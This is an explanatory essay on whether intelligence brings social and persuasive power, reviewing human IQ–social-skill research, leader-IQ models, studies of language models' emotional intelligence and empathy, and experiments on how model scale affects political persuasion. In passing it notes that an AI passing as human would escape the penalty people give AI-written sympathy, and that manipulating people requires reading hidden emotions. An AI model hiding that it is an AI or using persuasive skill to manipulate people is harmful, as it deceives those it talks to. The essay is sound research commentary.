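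Humphrey thinks people often reason badly about nature because they treat it as a social partner. They try to bargain with the weather through prayer, or keep betting on red at roulette as if the wheel might eventually give in. He suspects this habit helped people discover farming, since a gardener has to respond to plants as they grow, but he thinks scientists made progress largely by training themselves out of it. If he's right, becoming better at science can mean relying less on social thinking.

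The inference is even weaker for machines, because they don't share our evolutionary history. The social brain hypothesis might explain why humans have both general intelligence and social skill, but it gives no reason to expect both in a program trained only on proofs.

TheScienceBreaker's *food for thought recipe for bigger brains*, a summary of the 2017 diet study, suggests instead that intelligence for hunting and cooking may have come first and that complex social skills then built on it. That wouldn't show whether good engineers are socially skilled either.

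Humphrey proposed a better test of social skill, in which a subject could reach a goal only by adapting to a partner who kept changing in response. If his theory was right, this would also test high-level intelligence. He suggested that the partner could be a "social robot" controlled by a computer.

### Has evolution left any room for improvement?

The argument that humans are already near the limit of social skill is evolutionary. For a very long time, people who could win allies and mates or avoid being cheated had more children, while hardly anyone had more children because they could prove theorems. Selection should therefore have brought persuasion and resistance to persuasion much closer to their limits than mathematics, so machines should surpass us in mathematics long before they do in persuasion.

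It's reasonable to expect that people are better adapted to persuasion than to algebra, since most children learn to plead and bargain without lessons. But a long history of selection for an ability doesn't mean that machines can't surpass it. Selection improved the speed of cheetahs for millions of years, and cars are faster. Natural selection works within the limits of a body and stops improving an ability when further gains would do more harm than good. Humphrey expected his ratchet to stop at this point, and he thought the limit would be the time that social life takes up. The human brain uses about a fifth of the energy in a 2,000-calorie diet, or about 20 watts. A machine can use far more power and doesn't need to spend time finding food.

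Brains may not have reached the best size for their owners' way of life. In Grabowski and colleagues' main model, a species takes about 190 million years to evolve halfway to its ideal brain size, which is 2.6 times the history covered by their family tree. The estimate is very uncertain, and monkeys in the Americas seem to adapt much faster, in about 1.3 million years. Brain size is also a poor measure of persuasive skill. Still, we can't assume that an ability has reached its limit just because selection has acted on it for a long time.

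An arms race also doesn't necessarily show that persuasive skill has reached a limit. If speakers and listeners both improve, the average speaker may be no more successful after a million years than at the start. People's difficulty persuading each other could mean that listeners have kept up with speakers, rather than that speakers have run out of ways to improve.

Whether people's defences against deception protect them from machines depends on how those defences work. Watching for a nervous face is useless against a machine that communicates in text, but distrusting strangers who want something should work against machines as well. We can't infer from evolutionary theory how much people rely on each defence, so we need experiments on how people decide whom to believe.

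Machines could still surpass us in mathematics first, but for a reason unrelated to human evolution. A computer can check a formal proof almost immediately, so a program can practise on millions of them. Finding out whether someone has really changed their mind takes a person and perhaps several weeks. This obstacle could shrink if developers found a way to measure persuasion faster or with fewer people. The AI systems that beat champion debaters in typed conversations in 2026 are evidence against a long delay, at least for that form of persuasion.

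## Do more intelligent people have more social influence?

To study how intelligence relates to social skill, psychologists give people an IQ test, measure how well each person reads or influences others, and correlate the two. The correlation is usually positive but small, around 0.2, so more intelligent people are a little better with others on average, with many exceptions. The correlation also seems to be weaker for leading people than for understanding them.

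### Understanding other people

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people see photographs of only a person's eyes and quickly pick which of four words best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues designed the test. They found no significant correlation between scores and intelligence, and concluded that the test measured something rapid and unconscious. The lack of correlation would have been evidence that humans have a separate mental system for dealing with people.

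More data overturned their finding. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) pooled 77 results from 3,583 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between IQ and scores on the eyes test (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.29). If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher IQ will do better on the test about 58 percent of the time. The individual results ranged from −0.34 to 0.80, but the lowest came from six men and the highest from 20 relatives of people with schizophrenia, so neither is strong evidence.

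Verbal ability and nonverbal reasoning mattered equally, though Baker and colleagues had expected verbal ability to matter more. They couldn't explain why the average correlation was 0.15 in studies that used the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of IQ tests, but 0.32 in studies that used other intelligence tests.

The true correlation is probably stronger than 0.24, because the eyes test is unreliable, meaning that the same person may get quite a different score a month later. Such random errors weaken the measured correlation. Psychologists correct for them by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error and 0 means only random error. Nobody knows the exact reliability of the eyes test. If it were 0.6 and the IQ test's were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.24 / √(0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33.

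Other tests of social understanding give similar results. In the Strange Stories and Faux Pas tests, people read about a social situation and explain what a character meant or what someone shouldn't have said. Baker and colleagues cite correlations of 0.18 to 0.24 between intelligence and scores on these tests in ordinary adults. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and how accurately people judge others from their expressions, voices and behaviour, across 38 samples with 2,988 people. Later work on recognising emotions, with 133 samples, also found a correlation of 0.19, and the link was stronger for tests that present face, voice and body together than for still pictures.

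The strongest link comes from a conference presentation by Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues, *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, which reported a correlation of 0.55 between general intelligence and the ability to recognise emotions through several channels. Intelligence had no relation to how well people recognised faces. This makes sense if recognising emotions takes some reasoning, while recognising faces depends on a specialised faculty.

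These results fit poorly with the theory that the mind has entirely separate systems for people and objects. The eyes test correlates at only 0.29 with the Strange Stories and Faux Pas tests, so an IQ score predicts how well someone reads eyes almost as well as another test of social understanding does. Still, a correlation of 0.24, or even 0.33, leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some of it may come from a specialised social ability. Baker and colleagues say their analysis can't refute such theories. They also cite studies in which humanities students did better on the eyes test than physical science students, which gives some support to the stereotype of the nerd.

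### Emotional intelligence

Many emotional intelligence questionnaires ask people to rate their own skill with feelings, so they mostly measure how highly people think of themselves. Ability tests instead set problems with better and worse answers, such as how to calm an angry colleague. A 2004 analysis cited by Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between emotional intelligence and general mental ability.

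Psychologists often arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and three colleagues compared several statistical models and concluded that emotional intelligence could be another of the broad abilities. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion using different tests with 830 people.

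This is good evidence that at least part of social skill belongs to general intelligence in the broad sense. It's weaker evidence that the parts rise together, because two broad abilities in the hierarchy can be only loosely related. A person may have a large vocabulary and be very bad at mentally rotating shapes. Someone can also know how to calm an angry colleague but fail to do it when the colleague is shouting.

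### Leading other people

Leadership is the best-studied form of social influence. Timothy Judge, a psychologist then at the University of Florida, searched for every published study that correlated intelligence with leadership. According to the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), nearly 95 percent of the studies measured intelligence with written tests. The rest relied on how smart a leader seemed to others, which is a poor measure because people may rate leaders they admire as more intelligent.

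*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports that Judge and his colleagues Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' measured intelligence and people's ratings of their effectiveness. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two leaders would get the better rating about 55 percent of the time. Judge thought personality mattered more. He said Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, though very different, were both charismatic partly because they were extroverts.

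The gap between 0.17 for leadership and 0.24 for the eyes test is probably larger than it looks, because Antonakis and colleagues write the leadership figure with the symbol psychologists use for a corrected correlation, while the 0.24 is uncorrected. We should expect a gap if influence requires more than understanding people. For example, if intelligence helped people lead only by helping them understand others, its correlation with leadership would equal its correlation with understanding multiplied by the correlation between understanding and leadership. If those were 0.33 and 0.5, the result would be about 0.17. The 0.5 is invented, but the example shows how a moderate correlation can become a weak one after one more step.

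Ratings of leaders measure influence only indirectly, because a boss may get good ratings for planning well without changing anyone's mind. The price a negotiator gets and the revenue a salesperson brings in are more direct measures, though revenue also depends on the product and the territory. Questionnaires on manipulative personality are less useful because they measure how willing people are to use others rather than how often they succeed.

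Among American presidents, the link between intelligence and success depends on which outcome is measured. Simonton found a correlation of 0.55 between presidents' estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance. Antonakis and colleagues, who reanalysed his figures for 41 presidents, think the true correlation could be about 0.69. Yet the most intelligent presidents entered office with the narrowest majorities. In 1969 the psychologist Cecil Gibb cynically wrote that more intelligence means wiser government, but "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". So intelligence may help a president to govern without helping him to win votes. The 0.55 should be treated with some caution because the presidents' intelligence was estimated rather than tested, and a president's reputation could raise both that estimate and the historians' ratings.

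### Can a leader be too intelligent?

In 1985, Simonton had proposed an explanation for the crowd's preference. He developed it in stages, using an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16 points.

He began with the idea that people accept a leader who is better than they are at solving problems. A person with an IQ of 100 scores higher than half of an average group, someone with 116 scores higher than 84 percent, and someone with 132 scores higher than 98 percent. If influence depended only on this, each further 16 points would add less of it than the last, but higher intelligence would never reduce it.

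Next he allowed for people who can't follow what the leader says. He assumed that a leader can get through to people up to 16 points below. This favours leaders close to the average, where most people are, and the best IQ on this measure is only 108. But a leader with an IQ of 108 is exposed to criticism from the 31 percent of the group who are more intelligent. Simonton therefore subtracted the share who can criticise the leader from the share who can follow. For a group with an average IQ of 100, the calculation gives these results:

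| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent people who can follow | More intelligent people who can criticise | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 148 | 2% | 0% | 2 |

The exact peak comes from a little calculus. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below that level, the difference is

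2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1.

Predicted influence peaks at z = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19, which is an IQ of 119. In the last stage of his model, Simonton let the group's average IQ vary. A group with an average of 110 should prefer a leader with an IQ of about 129, so a physicist who is too hard to follow at a town meeting might do well as head of a laboratory. The best IQ for a leader is also lower if the group mainly wants emotional support, and higher if it mainly wants problems solved.

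### The test with managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on mid-level managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. They had ratings for 379 leaders, 171 of whom had also taken a 12-minute intelligence test. On average, about eight people rated each leader anonymously. Most were subordinates, and the rest were colleagues and the leader's boss. The companies' personnel offices supplied the raters, so the leaders couldn't choose who rated them.

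The leaders had an average IQ of about 111. Antonakis and colleagues guessed that the people under them averaged about 106, and so predicted that leadership ratings would peak at a leader IQ of 124. After they allowed for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, the ratings rose with IQ, levelled off at about 120 and then fell. The pattern held for eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others or setting out a strategy. At an IQ of 106, one extra standard deviation of IQ went with ratings about 0.55 standard deviations higher, but at 128, higher IQ went with lower ratings.

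Adding IQ as a straight-line effect explained only about half a percent more of the variation in ratings, on average, while allowing for a curve explained another 3.4 percent. Some of the weak correlations in earlier research could therefore come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

The evidence is stronger for the rise up to an IQ of 120 than for the fall after it. If the leaders' scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 had an IQ of 128 or more. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola, which must fall after its peak, so their curve might show a fall even if the true relation only flattened out. They did check for outliers, and leaving out the one doubtful case made the bend stronger.

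Another problem is that everyone in the study was already a manager. If a company promotes people who are either brilliant or very good with others, a manager with an IQ of 95 must be good with people, while one with an IQ of 135 may have been promoted for intelligence alone. More intelligent managers would then tend to have weaker social skills, even if intelligence and social skill were unrelated in the wider population. The study's controls for personality should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

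Even if the fall is real, it is in how people perceive leaders and may not extend to what leaders achieve. Antonakis and colleagues expect the peak to come at a much higher level of intelligence among chief executives, and they cite evidence that people in the top 1 percent of intelligence are overrepresented among the heads of the largest American companies.

The reason for the fall matters more for AI than where exactly it occurs. In Simonton's theory, very intelligent leaders fail because they talk over people's heads, and the theory assumes that they don't simplify. Antonakis and colleagues give a reason for this assumption, which is that a simple message may sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. This is a real difficulty for a manager who addresses a whole department, but much less of one for a persuader who talks to one person at a time and can adjust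 to each. Antonakis and colleagues note that if a leader could simplify and everyone accepted the result, the first version of the theory would apply again and extra intelligence would never hurt.

### Quick thinking and charisma

IQ may also be the wrong mental ability to look at. ScienceBlog's *Quick thinkers are charismatic* describes two studies, with 417 people in total, by the psychologist William von Hippel and his colleagues, who had noticed that charismatic public figures tend to think quickly. Participants took intelligence and personality tests, then answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. In the second study they also had to spot a dot or identify a pattern quickly. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were.

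People who think faster got higher ratings for charisma, even after the researchers controlled for IQ and personality. Von Hippel had expected mental speed to matter less than IQ, but it mattered more. He thinks quick thinkers can consider many possible replies before a pause becomes awkward. Speed may also help people hide an inappropriate reaction.

This supports the view that charm is cognitive, and it helps explain why slow, careful thinkers can have high IQs but little charisma. Part of the result may be close to circular, because "quick-witted" was one of the three words the friends rated, and people who answer quickly naturally seem quick-witted. Speed also didn't predict how well people handled conflict or interpreted feelings, although the researchers had expected it to. So even in humans, a mental ability that helps with one social skill may help little with another.

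### Extending the line to a machine

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that control over the world rises rapidly with intelligence. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a question on an internet forum, asks whether anyone has tried to measure how rapidly it does. For manipulation, it suggests comparing the intelligence of successful politicians and media personalities with their height and looks. The correlations allow a similar rough estimate.

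Suppose that IQ and influence have a correlation of 0.25. A woman with an IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average, so her predicted influence is 0.25 × 4 = 1 standard deviation above average. That would put her ahead of about 84 percent of people, which is high but not alarming, since about one person in six has at least that much influence.

Now allow for measurement error. If the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of influence has one of 0.5, the correlation becomes

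0.25 / √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Her predicted influence rises to about 1.5 standard deviations above average, ahead of 93 percent of people. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible. In the study of managers, averaging about eight people's ratings of each leader gave a reliability of about 0.6, and a single person's rating was far less reliable. The prediction is also only an average, and people with an IQ of 160 would still differ in influence almost as much as people in general do.

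If we extend the same line far enough, it reaches superhuman persuasion. With a correlation of 0.37, the average person with an IQ of about 290 would have a level of influence found in one person in a million. With a correlation of 0.25, that would take an IQ of about 385. So a weak correlation doesn't imply that a vastly more intelligent mind would be a mediocre persuader. But we shouldn't trust the line at IQs this high to support either conclusion.

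An IQ of 290 has no clear meaning. IQ scores compare people, and nobody has been that far above the average, so there is no way to tell a score of 290 from one of 385. The line also comes from people with a narrow range of scores. The managers' test scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, compared with 7.3 for a broader population. A correlation of 0.29 in the population would shrink to about 0.25 in a group like theirs. That shrinkage is easy to correct for, but the managers' curve suggests that the line may also bend.

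A correlation also depends on how much other factors vary. People differ in looks, drive, confidence and jobs, all of which affect their influence. If these other differences were half as large and intelligence helped exactly as much as before, the correlation would rise from 0.25 to about 0.46. A low correlation may therefore mean that intelligence has little effect, or that it has a large effect but other factors together have a larger one. This is another reason why Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world is weak evidence about what intelligence can do.

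Some of the correlation between intelligence and social influence in humans may have causes other than social skill. A high test score can get someone into a good university and then into a job with authority, and people listen to those in authority. An AI with the same score wouldn't automatically get the job. It also wouldn't have a human ambition to get ahead, unless its developers gave it some equivalent.

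The most serious difficulty is that differences between people may not resemble differences between kinds of mind, which is the point of Yudkowsky's image of giants who differ by millimetres. Engine power hardly predicts the winner of a race between cars with nearly identical engines, but it still explains why a car would beat a bicycle.

Abilities that occur together in people don't necessarily occur together in a program. Vocabulary is such a good guide to people's reasoning ability that many IQ tests include it, but a spell-checker contains more words than any human knows and can't reason.

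## Do language models read emotions and show empathy better than people do?

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models written tests of emotional intelligence that psychologists give people. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They scored 81 percent on average, while the people in the original studies of the tests scored 56 percent. In other experiments, people who compare sympathetic messages from humans and AI systems usually rate the AI's messages higher.

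### Five tests of emotional intelligence

In one test question, a colleague you like tells you in tears that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The five possible answers are to listen until he calms down and risk being late; cancel the meeting and take him for coffee; tell him the meeting is too important and offer to talk another day; bring him along to plan the handover with your supervisor; or cancel the meeting and start on the handover at once. Each answer represents a way of handling conflict, such as compromise or avoidance, and a psychological theory determines which is correct.

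Each model took each of the five tests ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Score from guessing | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 25% | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone probably feels, or what caused the feeling | 20% | 78% | 60% |
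| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions that a longer story describes | 20% | 85% | 67% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Two thoughts they would have when upset at work | 50% | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | What they would do about another person's emotion | 20% | 75% | 45% |

Someone who guesses on the Regulation test scores 50% on average, because two of the four thoughts are helpful and choosing one helpful and one unhelpful thought earns half a mark.

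The models were much better than the average person, but not always better than the best people. On the test of emotion understanding, their average score was about 1.4 standard deviations above the average of the 200 Australian students who took it. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, about one student in twelve did at least as well as the models' average. The proportion was about one in six on the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test and close to zero on the Emotion Management and Regulation tests.

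The size of the gap also depends on which people take the test. In a later study by Schlegel and colleagues, 90 British and American adults scored 69 percent on a short version of the Emotion Management test, compared with 52 percent for the original students on the full test.

ChatGPT-o1, a more capable model that reasons at length before it answers, beat ChatGPT-4 on four of the tests but scored lower on managing other people's emotions, with 74 percent to ChatGPT-4's 82 percent.

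### Memory or understanding?

The models may have seen the questions before. Anyone can download the full lists of questions for three of the tests, and a language model's training data includes a great deal of the internet. The Regulation questions are under copyright, so if memory explained the results, we would expect the models to do worse on that test. Their 86 percent has to be corrected for guessing:

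(86 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 72 percent.

The same correction gives between 69 and 81 percent for the other four tests, so the models did about as well on the copyrighted questions as on the others. They also lost about a fifth of the marks on two of the tests that anyone can download, which would be odd if they had memorized the answers. But copyright doesn't reliably keep a text out of training data, and that data certainly includes many similar situations from advice columns and management books.

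Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and their correct answers for all five tests. To check that it hadn't just reworded the old questions, they asked 434 people to compare the old and new situations. About 88 percent of the new ones were not very similar to any original. Another 467 people each took one of the original tests and ChatGPT-4's version of it. They averaged 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the new versions. People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on the new version (r = 0.46), which suggests that ChatGPT-4's answers were mostly sensible.

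Although the averages were similar, the results differed widely between tests. People scored 93 percent on the new Emotion Management test, up from 69 percent on the original, which means many of the new questions were too easy. On the new Emotion Knowledge test they scored only 47 percent, down from 68. ChatGPT-4 could invent plausible emotional situations, but a psychologist would still have to try them out and discard the bad ones.

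Another way to distinguish understanding from memory is to change a familiar question slightly. Researchers have done this with tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In a typical false-belief task, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, Tom moves them while she is out, and the test-taker has to say that Anna will look in the drawer. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave several kinds of theory-of-mind test to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. According to a summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both got nearly all the false-belief tasks right, and GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony. But GPT-4 struggled to notice when someone in a story made a faux pas. LLaMA2-70B seemed good at this, but perhaps only because it tended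 to assume that people don't know things, which is the right answer in a story about an innocent blunder.

Now suppose the drawer is glass and Anna can see that it is empty. Someone who understands the story will change their answer, but someone who has only learned the usual pattern may not. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ullman, who found that models failed after trivial changes to theory-of-mind tasks. Those models are now old, and Kosinski found in 2024 that newer models did better than older ones on false-belief tasks. But irrelevant details can still affect a model's answers. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) added user profiles to two of the tests that Schlegel and colleagues had used. The profiles should not affect the correct answers, but they changed the models' emotional reasoning.

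*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes the hypothesis that people develop theory of mind partly through language, for example by hearing verbs about what others think. If this is right, people also learn about minds partly from words, which weakens some people's objection that a model passes these tests only because it has learned which words tend to follow which.

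### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

A high score on an emotional intelligence test shows that the test-taker agrees with psychologists. Experts chose the correct answers for the Emotion Management test, while the answers to the other four tests come largely from theories of emotion and conflict. Language models are trained on a lot of psychology, so we should expect them to do well. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people judged some of a model's "wrong" answers to be reasonable. This scoring also makes the tests unsuitable for detecting superhuman skill, because someone who understood people better than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

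Another problem is that the two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test ask people what they would think or do, while Schlegel and colleagues asked the models to choose the correct answers. A man who knows he should stay calm but admits that he would blame his boss loses marks. This may be why people scored only 56 percent on the Regulation test, just above chance. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between how people behave and what psychologists recommend, rather than a difference in what people and models know.

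A defender of the models can reply that the tests have the same faults when people take them. People also learn the answers from books and advice, and can choose the best response on paper but lose their temper in real life. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a high score as proof of knowledge in a person but not in a machine.

A language model that knows about emotions isn't necessarily socially skilled. Schlegel and colleagues cite evidence that people who know more about emotions seem warmer and more competent to others during conflicts at work. But people usually pick up this knowledge while dealing with others, so they also practice using it. A model can learn it from text alone, so the link between knowledge and skill may be weaker in models.

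In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in English and Chinese. Part of the test had questions with correct answers, such as what a character feels or how serious a crisis is. The other part had open-ended conversations about emotional problems. The researchers compared the models' conversations in pairs and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

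GPT-5 came second on the questions in both languages, but in the conversations it came last of the nine models in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with mediocre scores on the questions, had the best English conversations. GPT-5 won only 1.4 percent of its English comparisons with it, excluding draws. Across the nine models, the correlation between performance on the questions and in the conversations is about −0.1 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that models with better answers had better conversations.

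One of the conversations was about a woman who had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, another Chinese model, described how it must have felt to force a smile through dinner and pointed out that he had remembered someone else's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her communication frameworks and a list of options.

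GPT-5 may have understood her just as well. Lv and colleagues think such differences come from how companies train models to behave in conversation, rather than from the models' size or general intelligence. If they're right, a more intelligent model won't automatically be better at comforting people. GPT-5 came second in English at helping people regulate their emotions, so its practical style has some advantages.

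All nine models did poorly at recognising emotions that people were hiding. In English, none got more than 38 percent of these questions right. In one question, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the younger colleague felt hurt, but the correct answer was annoyed. The low scores don't show that people would do better, because the questions may be hard or the answers debatable. Still, anyone who wants to persuade or manipulate people needs to notice what those people are trying to hide.

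### Who writes the kinder reply?

Doctors were the first professionals to be rated less empathetic than a language model in a well-known study. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the raters called 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic but only 5 percent of the doctors'. The comparison wasn't very fair, because ChatGPT's answers were much longer, and a doctor on a forum may only want to give the facts.

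*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from people who were trying to be kind. Both responded to ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate writers in a group of ten. Readers who didn't know who had written each reply rated GPT-4's 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, compared with 3.50 for the human ones. In the third experiment, the human writers were trained volunteers from a crisis helpline, and GPT-4's replies were again rated higher, at 4.08 to 3.47. GPT-4's advantage was larger for replies to bad experiences than to good ones.

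The crisis volunteers were trained to help people by telephone, where tone of voice and silence matter, so they may not be the strongest comparison for written replies. In a separate comparison, readers rated the volunteers' replies no higher than those of the selected amateurs. The 556 participants were also judging replies to someone else's troubles. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4 wrote better short sympathetic messages than these people did, but not that it would be better at talking to someone in a crisis.

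In an earlier experiment, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), researchers asked people to describe a complicated situation they were facing, then sent each of them a reply from either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did.

### What changes when people know it's an AI

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured the effect of the label alone, that is, whether people are told a reply came from a human or an AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply. Those who believed a person had written it rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who knew an AI had.

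The effect is moderate. In one of the studies, it was 0.34 standard deviations, so if we pick one person from each group at random, the one who believed the author was human gives the higher rating about 60 percent of the time. Zhao (2025) found an effect of 0.47 in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a course project with 272 participants and a newer model.

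These results don't contradict the experiments in which AI did better, because Rubin and colleagues didn't compare AI replies with human ones. An AI can write better replies than a person and still get less credit for them when people know an AI wrote them. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured both effects together. GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points to 0.38 when readers knew who had written each reply. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people received replies about their own lives, and AI's lead disappeared when the replies were labeled accurately.

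People also tend to choose human empathy over AI empathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a person or an AI would reply to them, then received a reply from that source. They chose the person 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, but only about 0.2 points when the human replies came from the skilled writers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments.

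In the last of the four studies, participants wrote about their own lives, and the AI's ratings were about 0.26 points higher. But participants may have chosen the AI for problems that suited it, which would have raised its ratings. In all four studies, participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, although a chatbot writes them in seconds.

So an AI can be better than most people at finding sympathetic words but still be at a disadvantage when people decide whom to turn to. An AI that passed as human would avoid this disadvantage, at least until people became suspicious. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected a human writer of using AI rated the reply as less empathic. Similarly, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people thought advice from a doctor working with an AI was no more empathic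 than advice from an AI alone.

Labels may matter less when the aim is to change someone's opinion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labels had no effect on how persuasive political messages were. One possible reason is that the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, whereas sympathy is worth less if nobody feels it. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care.

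## Do more capable models persuade better?

Larger language models change people's minds more than smaller ones do when all have had the same training in conversation. The advantage is modest and hard to detect among the models that companies sell. Those models also differ in their post-training, the training a developer applies after a model has learned from text.

The best evidence is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran its three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated a political position before and after a typed conversation with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories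 or presenting facts and evidence. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

The experiments covered 707 positions and involved 42,357 people. Many took part more than once, and counting them each time gives 76,977 participants.

### Measuring the size of a model

Hackenburg and colleagues used 17 models with no special training in persuasion to study the effect of scale. They measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model on its text. For models whose developers publish the details, their figures follow a simple rule:

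compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), so its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 5,000 times as many as were used to train Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study.

Larger models usually take more compute to train, but not always. Llama 3 8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B, yet it took over twice as much compute to train because its training used almost four times as much text.

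OpenAI and xAI don't publish these details, so the researchers used outside estimates for their models. The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from industry insiders' remarks that the model took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

### What a tenfold increase adds

| Models compared | Change in persuasive effect for each tenfold increase in compute | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 models | +1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
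| Models with identical post-training | +1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row gives the fairest test. Hackenburg and colleagues trained openly available models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences in post-training can't explain the result. The largest model had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest. Over that range, a slope of 1.83 adds up to almost 7 percentage points, a large difference in persuasion.

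The interval in the third row is wide enough to include the slope for all 17 models, so the row doesn't show that scale stops mattering in commercial models. The slope does seem lower than in the second row, since the difference was statistically significant, but there were only a few commercial models and each had different post-training.

Four of them show how irregular the pattern is:

| Model | Estimated compute compared with GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
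| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 pp |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 pp |

The correlation between persuasive effect and the logarithm of compute is about −0.27 in this table. Four models are far too few to show that larger models are worse persuaders, but knowing only how much compute each one used would not have helped anyone guess which was the most persuasive.

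### Two versions of GPT-4o

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive. Across all 17 models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a model with 100 times the compute of the leading ones would be 3.19 points more persuasive than they are, a smaller gain than the one from changing GPT-4o's post-training.

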